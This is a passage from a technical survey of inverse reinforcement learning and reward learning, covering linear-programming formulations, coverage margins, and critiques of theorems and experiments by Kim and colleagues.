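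Checking whether a given reward belongs to a non-convex set can still be quick. In PIRLO, the exact test is a bilinear program, which multiplies unknown transition probabilities by unknown later values. The relaxed test, however, takes time proportional to $HS^2A\log S$, where $A$ here is the number of actions. In the ferry example, the relaxed super-feasible set is the same non-convex set as before.

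Choosing a policy can be hard even when the set of feasible rewards is convex. Lazzati and Metelli discuss the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over a bounded feasible set. To evaluate a policy by this criterion, one must find the reward under which it loses most to the best alternative. The best alternative's value is the highest of many linear functions of the reward, so the search maximises a convex function, which can have a local peak at every corner of the set. Without extra constraints on behaviour, one can solve a separate linear program for each deterministic alternative. With two actions per state, this requires 1,024 programs for ten states and about $10^{30}$ for 100 states.

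The choice of function class can also make the problem non-convex. Kim and colleagues note that their problem remains linear or convex only if the parameterisation of the reward is too, and they leave non-convex function classes to later work. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues train neural networks with a loss that is convex in the rewards and values but not in the network's weights, and they do not prove that this training converges.

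Robust fitting adds a combinatorial problem. The trimmed fit of Mandal and colleagues involves choosing which comparisons to discard, and there are about $10^{23}$ ways to discard 10 comparisons out of 1,000. Fitting a linear reward to a fixed selection is a concave problem, and finding the best selection for a fixed reward only requires sorting the comparisons by likelihood. Choosing both together is hard in general, and their alternating algorithm is guaranteed to reach only an approximate stationary point.

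### Why the ellipsoid penalty is easier to optimise

The penalty that Zhu and colleagues use for comparisons is also nonlinear, but the resulting optimization problem is convex. In the pessimistic score $\hat\theta^\top u - f\,\lVert M^{-1/2}u\rVert$, only $u$ depends on the policy. Since $u$ is the occupancy-weighted average of the features minus the fixed reference vector, it changes linearly with the occupancy measure. The norm is convex, so subtracting it from a linear term makes the score concave in the occupancy measure.

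The permitted occupancies also form a convex set. They must be non-negative, and the flow into each state must equal the flow out, which is a linear constraint when the transition probabilities are known. The learner therefore maximises a concave function over a convex set, so any local maximum is a global maximum. In RLP the penalty curves in the same direction, but the difficulty arises because the learner searches for a reward, and its objective can put negative weight on the penalised pairs. Here the learner searches for a policy, and the penalty is always subtracted.

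Suppose two responses to a single prompt have estimated rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, and differ from the reference by equal and opposite amounts in a direction that annotators' comparisons rarely covered. Each has a penalty of 0.4, so their scores are 0.1 and −0.1. A policy that gives each response half the time has an average reward of 0.4 and no penalty, because the two uncertain differences cancel. Its score is 0.4, the highest of any mixture of the two. The best pessimistic policy can therefore be random even when one response has a higher estimated reward.

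The problem is concave in the occupancy measure but not in a policy network's weights. It also becomes harder if the learner takes the worst case over unknown transition probabilities, because these probabilities multiply the rewards.

Mandal and colleagues approach a similar problem by searching over reward parameters $\theta$. For a given $\theta$, an offline learning algorithm finds the best policy and its value. That value is the maximum of many linear functions of $\theta$, so it is convex, and the learner minimizes it over a convex confidence set. This can still take many runs of the offline algorithm. For a corrupted share $\varepsilon$, the bound on the number of runs grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ when the learner has to infer the slope from noisy evaluations, and as $1/\varepsilon$ when it uses a method that computes the slope. At 1% corruption, these factors are a million and a hundred.

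## Convex alternatives: linear programs and fixed margins

A linear program maximises a linear function of some unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers can handle many thousands of unknowns, and the solutions that meet the constraints always form a convex set. In 2000, Ng and Russell formulated inverse reinforcement learning as a linear program for an environment the learner knows. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, rewrote Ng and Russell's version for a standard modelling tool and extended it to demonstrations that are inconsistent with optimal behaviour. Kim and colleagues adapted the approach to offline data, where the learner must estimate the environment from the log.

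### Planning as a linear program

Finding the best policy for a known reward is a linear program if the unknown is the occupancy measure $d$:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\mu_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The flow equation requires the time spent in each state to equal the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from elsewhere.

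Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, which bounds the best achievable value. Here the dual looks for a number $v(s)$ for each state:

$$\min_v\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s) \quad\text{with}\quad v(s) \ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Any $v$ that satisfies these inequalities gives an upper bound on the average reward of every policy. An expert is therefore optimal exactly when some $v$ makes this bound equal to the expert's average reward.

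For the delivery cart, $v = 6$ at both ends satisfies the conditions. The main road meets its inequality exactly, since $6 = 0.6 + 5.4$, and the shortcut meets its inequality with a slack of 0.2. The bound is $0.1\times 6 = 0.6$, which is what the main-road expert earns per step. Slack plays the same role as the advantage function in Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP). The conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$ together, so the rewards that satisfy them form a polyhedron, a convex region with flat faces.

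### Rescaling by the expert's occupancy

Offline, the learner has to estimate $P$. For a pair with one visit, that means dividing by one, and the estimate can be far off. Kim and colleagues avoid the division by describing each policy by its ratio to the expert, $w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_e(s,a)$. The program then needs only three quantities:

$$r(s,a)\,d_e(s,a), \qquad d_e(s,a), \qquad d_e(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

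The last two measure how often the expert uses a pair and how often a particular state follows it. With $N$ trajectories, the error in either frequency is on the order of $1/\sqrt N$ or less, even for a rare pair.

Instead of penalizing rare pairs, Kim and colleagues compare the expert only with policies whose ratios are at most some limit $B$. This works because an error at a rare pair matters only to a policy with a large ratio there. $B$ is a concentrability coefficient, with the expert's data as the dataset. The shortcut-out policy has a coefficient of 50 on the cart's log, so it is included in the comparison only if $B$ is at least 50.

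The rescaling comes from work on observed rewards. In *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*, Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) use it to find a policy whose loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples, provided the data cover one optimal policy well.

### The relaxed program and its guarantee

Estimated frequencies rarely satisfy the flow equations exactly, even for the expert, so Kim and colleagues allow a total violation of up to $\epsilon_x$. A small violation is tolerable because, as Ozdaglar and colleagues showed, a total violation of $x$ changes the reward of the resulting policy by at most $x/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards are between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a violation of 0.01 changes the reward by at most 0.2.

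The dual of the relaxed program gives the estimated set. It contains every reward between −1 and 1 for which some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for each visited pair}$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)+\epsilon_x\max_s|v(s)|-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\hat d_e(s,a)\le\epsilon_g$$

The second line limits the gap between the bound and the expert's estimated reward to $\epsilon_g$, which the user chooses. Kim and colleagues write the term with the maximum using $2^{|S|}$ vectors of plus and minus ones. The form above replaces those vectors with one extra unknown, but it describes the same set and is still a linear program.

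Theorem 3.3 states that if $\epsilon_x$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-3\delta$ the expert falls short of every policy with ratios up to $B$ by at most

$$\epsilon_g+(1+B)\gamma^H+(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+B(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac{2|S||A|\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the length of the trajectories. The proof shows that any such policy satisfies the relaxed flow equations. The gap condition then prevents it from beating the expert by more than $\epsilon_g$ on the estimated rewards, and the remaining terms cover the estimation errors.

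The second term doesn't shrink as trajectories are added. In the paper's experiment, where $\gamma = 0.95$, $H = 20$ and $B = 100$, it is 36, although two policies can't differ by more than 2. Keeping the bound, excluding $\epsilon_g$, near 0.2 at 70% confidence would take about 120 million trajectories of 135 steps each.

The value of $\epsilon_g$ also means little until the scale of the reward is fixed. Multiplying $r$ and $v$ by 0.001 divides the gap by a thousand, so even a reward that strongly favours the shortcut enters the set once it is scaled down enough. The theorem still holds for that reward, because the loss shrinks by the same factor.

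### Pairs the expert never visits

If a pair never appears in the data, the reward formula is zero divided by zero, and Kim and colleagues set the reward to 0. This is the middle of the range from −1 to 1, so it isn't pessimistic.

Suppose a perfect driver never takes a shortcut, and the reward is −1 on both main roads and 0 on the shortcuts. With $v = -10$ at each end, the inequalities for the main roads hold with equality. The shortcuts have no inequalities because the driver never visited them. The gap is $10\,\epsilon_x$, so with enough long trajectories this reward is in the set. A planner that uses it sends the cart down the shortcuts forever, because they earn 0 instead of −1.

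Read literally, the theorem rules this out. Kim and colleagues define $w$ as zero wherever the expert never goes, so the always-shortcut policy has a ratio of zero everywhere and satisfies any limit $B$. The error is in the rescaling step, which replaces the flow equations for $d$ with equations for $w$, although the two agree only if the policy stays on pairs the expert visits. Ozdaglar and colleagues require that $w$ times the data's share equal $d$, which is impossible for the always-shortcut policy. The guarantee therefore applies only to policies that stay on the expert's pairs, and for a driver who always takes the main road, the only such policy is the driver's own.

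Giving unvisited pairs the lowest reward would help, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a robot starts half its days in room A and half in room B, and the expert always stays in the starting room. Rewards of 0 for staying in A and 1 for staying in B fit this behaviour, since the log contains no other action. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in B forever is worth 10. Even with a reward of −1 for the move, going from A to B is worth $-1 + 9 = 8$, while staying in A is worth 0. Only a reward of −9 or less for the move would make staying in A optimal. This is why RLP's penalty can be as large as the value of a whole task.

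### Avoiding the zero reward

The zero reward is always in the estimated set. This is why Kim and colleagues maximise the gap to a deliberately poor policy, which they estimate from sample trajectories:

$$\max_r\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\big(\hat d_e(s,a)-\hat d_{\text{sub}}(s,a)\big)$$

In the cart example, a random policy spends a quarter of its time on each pair. If the shortcuts have zero reward, a reward of 1 on both main roads gives a gap of 0.5, while the harmful reward of −1 on both gives a gap of −0.5. This objective therefore avoids the failure above, although the theorem does not rule it out.

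As written, the program doesn't limit the rewards of unvisited pairs, because the constraints contain only the product of reward and visit frequency. Adding a lower limit of −1 would result in a reward of −1 for every unvisited pair that the poor policy tries. This would be more cautious than the published rule, which sets the reward of unvisited pairs to zero, and the program would still be linear.

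Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, instead exclude the zero reward with a linear equation that requires the slack, summed over all pairs, to equal 1. If the task can start in any state, a constant reward leaves no slack anywhere, so it violates the equation. For the cart, the two shortcuts' shortfalls must add up to 1. With continuous states there are infinitely many inequalities, and they enforce a random sample of them. Their method assumes a simulator that can generate transitions from any pair, which an offline learner lacks.

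### Comparisons as linear constraints

A comparison fits easily into this framework. Let $r(\tau)$ be the discounted total reward of trajectory $\tau$. Kim and colleagues require, for every recorded answer,

$$r(\tau_{\text{loser}})-r(\tau_{\text{winner}})\le\epsilon_r$$

This assumes nothing about how often people choose the better option. It also gives ten answers the same weight as a thousand, which is why it ranks the actions correctly in the three-action example where pessimistic maximum likelihood fails. A learner with both kinds of data can take the rewards that satisfy both sets of constraints, and the result is still convex.

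The tolerance $\epsilon_r$ is hard to set. If it is zero or more, the zero reward satisfies every constraint. A negative value such as −0.01 requires each winner to lead by at least 0.01, which excludes the zero reward. But if two annotators disagree about even one pair of trajectories, their constraints add up to $0\le 2\epsilon_r$, so $\epsilon_r$ can't be negative and the zero reward is allowed again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two judgements of the cart's roads, whose rewards differ by 0.2, would disagree about half the time.

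A separate slack for each answer would avoid this and keep the program linear. The learner could require the winner in each answer to lead by 0.1 and minimise the total shortfall. With 55 answers for the main road and 45 for the shortcut, equal rewards give a total shortfall of $100\times 0.1 = 10$. Putting the main road ahead by 0.1 reduces it to $45\times 0.2 = 9$, so the learner would favour the majority's choice.

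Theorem 4.1 is meant to show that rewards which fit the recorded comparisons also fit new ones. With $N_q$ comparisons and probability at least $1-\delta$, it bounds the chance that a new answer violates its constraint by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N_q}}$$

For 1,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 3.9%. The learner chooses the reward because it fits these comparisons, but the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the reward had been fixed before the data were collected.

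The difference can be large. Suppose there are a billion prompts with two responses each, a separate reward for every response, and annotators who answer by tossing a coin. A thousand comparisons will almost certainly involve a thousand different prompts, so some choice of rewards fits them all. On a new prompt, those rewards will be wrong at least half the time.

A valid bound has to hold for every reward the learner might choose. If there are $M$ possible rewards, the chance that any reward with a violation rate above $p$ fits all the data is at most $M e^{-pN_q}$. Setting this to $\delta$ gives

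$$p=\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{N_q}$$

For 20 state-action pairs with 200 possible reward levels each, $\ln M$ is 106 and $p$ is 11%. The proof of Theorem 3.3 also treats the reward as fixed, but this is easy to correct. The errors are linear in the reward, so it is enough to check the $2^{|S||A|}$ reward functions whose values are all −1 or 1, and the bound keeps its order of growth.

### The 2024 experiment

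Kim and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 10 states, two actions and 20-step trajectories, running it 200 times for each sample size. The true reward was always 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. They measured the distance between the best occupancies under the true and learned rewards, which ranges from 0 when the two are identical to 2 when they don't overlap.

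The linear programs generally had smaller errors than the likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues. Results improved with a smaller $\epsilon_g$ and with added comparisons, especially those that recorded the strength of the preference. In a test with comparisons alone, the linear program's error fell faster than the error of pessimistic maximum likelihood. The simulated annotators in that test always chose the better trajectory. This suits the linear program, because its hard constraints never conflicted, but it violates the assumptions of the maximum likelihood method.

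The experiment provides little evidence about thin coverage, because the expert took the better action 52% of the time and the worse one 48% in every state. The data therefore covered both actions everywhere, so neither the zero reward for unvisited pairs nor the restriction to the expert's support could have had much effect.

The published settings could also make the measured error depend partly on how the planner breaks ties. The proof needs $\epsilon_x$ to be at least $B(1+\gamma)\gamma^H$, which is 70 here, and the gap condition then forces $v$ to be almost zero. As a result, visited pairs have rewards that are negative or very close to zero, and together these can reduce the expert's reward by only about $\epsilon_g$. In the two programs without comparisons, $\epsilon_g$ was at most 0.001 for 100 trajectories, while an average pair accounted for 3% of the expert's time. The program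 could use up the whole reduction by giving one pair a reward of −0.03, which would leave the two actions nearly tied in the other nine states.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

The method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues has no problem of scale, because its rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. Their set contains every reward for which some $v$ satisfies the dual's inequalities and, for each demonstrator $k$ with occupancy $d_k$ and declared limit $\epsilon_k$,

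$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a)\le\epsilon_k$$

They prove two results on how closely this set matches the rewards that make the true best policy optimal. The first is useful when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. The second doesn't require a good demonstrator, but each seriously wrong reward must violate at least one demonstrator's limit.

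Visiting every state-action pair does not guarantee this. Suppose the main roads are worth 0.3 each and the shortcuts 0.2. One driver takes the main road only from the depot, and another takes it only from the shop. Together they cover all four pairs, and each loses exactly 0.05 per step. Each would lose the same amount if the two rewards were swapped, so no declared limits consistent with the truth can distinguish the true rewards from the swapped ones.

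### The coverage margin

Flat rewards, under which every policy is optimal, are also in the set. To discourage them, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues propose a margin $m$ on every pair that no demonstrator visited:

$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-r(s,a)\ge m$$

The margin is a fixed number, so the set stays convex. Their Theorem K.3 shows that, with this margin, a policy $d$ that spends a share $q$ of its time on unvisited pairs falls short of the best policy by at least $m\,q-\min_k\epsilon_k$.

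The proof takes a few lines. Write $\ell(s,a)$ for the slack, the left side of the inequality above. Averaging the slack over any policy's occupancy and using the flow equations gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\ell\,d=(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0\,v-\sum_{s,a}r\,d$$

For demonstrator $k$, the right side is at most $\epsilon_k$. For the policy $d$, the left side is at least $mq$, because the slack is at least $m$ on unvisited pairs and never negative elsewhere. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

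$$\sum_{s,a}r\,d_k-\sum_{s,a}r\,d=\sum_{s,a}\ell\,d-\sum_{s,a}\ell\,d_k\ge mq-\epsilon_k$$

The best policy earns at least as much as demonstrator $k$, and choosing the demonstrator with the smallest limit completes the proof.

With a margin of 0.3 and a smallest limit of 0.05, a policy that spends half its time on unvisited pairs loses at least $0.15-0.05 = 0.10$, while one that spends less than a sixth of its time there may lose nothing.

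The margin $m$ rules out flat rewards only if it exceeds the smallest limit, $\min_k\epsilon_k$, because raising every $v(s)$ by $m/(1-\gamma)$ adds $m$ to the slack of every pair and $m$ to every demonstrator's apparent loss. The inequality also contains the transition probabilities of unvisited pairs, which an offline learner doesn't know.

### Results with several demonstrators

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals. In one version, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and treated the others as if they didn't exist. In the other, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, with a declared limit of 0.1. The table shows how far the best policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

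| Demonstrators | Number | Linear program | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows one portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| Knowledge increases | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Knowledge increases | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |

In the first version, the linear program combined the demonstrators' separate knowledge, while the maximum-entropy method barely improved. The counterexample in which poor demonstrators outweigh a good one predicts this kind of failure. However, the measure would give a flat reward a perfect score of zero, because the best policy loses nothing under it. The objective discourages flat rewards by maximising the gap to a poor baseline, but the scores alone don't show how well a policy trained on the learned reward would perform.

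The second experiment was the arithmetic tool-calling test on a language model. The model's score was higher for the correct answer than for one with a single wrong tool in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The average was 70.2%, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy.

Part of this advantage may come from extra information in the new method's poor baseline, which the maximum-entropy objective did not have. The demonstrators replaced every tool they didn't know with the placeholder "unknown", and the baseline consisted of answers with that placeholder in every call. Subtracting the baseline therefore cancels the demonstrators' most common mistake.

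Neither experiment tested the coverage margin. The grid-world program and the language-model loss both omit it, and the paper's appendix of experimental settings gives no value for it. The language-model loss applies the constraint on actions only to recorded data, so the score of an unrecorded answer depends on how the network generalises.

### Margins that depend on the visit count

The coverage margin treats one visit like a thousand. A single visit by any demonstrator removes it completely, although one visit gives almost no information about where an action leads. A margin $b(s,a)$ that depends on the visit count would decline gradually. The learner can compute it before solving the program, so the constraint is still linear in $r$ and $v$. The proof of Theorem K.3 also carries over, with a shortfall of at least

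$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,b(s,a)-\min_k\epsilon_k$$

The table compares the two for the cart's log, with a margin of $0.5/\sqrt N$ for visited pairs and 0.5 for the unvisited one.

| State-action pair | Visits | Fixed margin | Count-based margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot, main road | 490 | 0 | 0.02 |
| depot, shortcut | 10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| shop, main road | 500 | 0 | 0.02 |
| shop, shortcut | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

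The shortcut-out policy never uses the unvisited pair, so the fixed margin gives no bound on its loss. Its average count-based margin is 0.09, so if the driver's declared limit is 0.05, the policy must lose at least 0.04. The margins also apply to the driver, whose own average is 0.024. If that average exceeded the limit, no reward would satisfy the constraints.

A count-based margin can also allow for errors in the estimated transitions. For each visited pair, the learner would require

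$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+\gamma\,c_N\big(\max v-\min v\big),\qquad c_N=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2^{|S|}|S||A|/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}}\right\}$$

This is again linear once two unknowns are added for the maximum and minimum of $v$. A standard concentration inequality ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true transitions satisfy the dual's inequality at every visited pair and for every $v$ at once. For an unvisited pair, the learner can require $v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$.

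The expert is then nearly optimal compared with all policies, including those that leave the data, apart from error in estimating the expert's own reward. In the two-room example, the extra constraint rules out the misleading reward, because the move from A would need a reward of −9 and the lowest allowed reward is −1. For the cart, both ends can have the same value, so the margin for transition errors disappears for all visited pairs, even rarely visited ones.

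The constraints also exclude rewards under which the expert makes a sacrifice, unless the log records where the alternative action leads. The sub-feasible set of Lazzati and colleagues has the same drawback.
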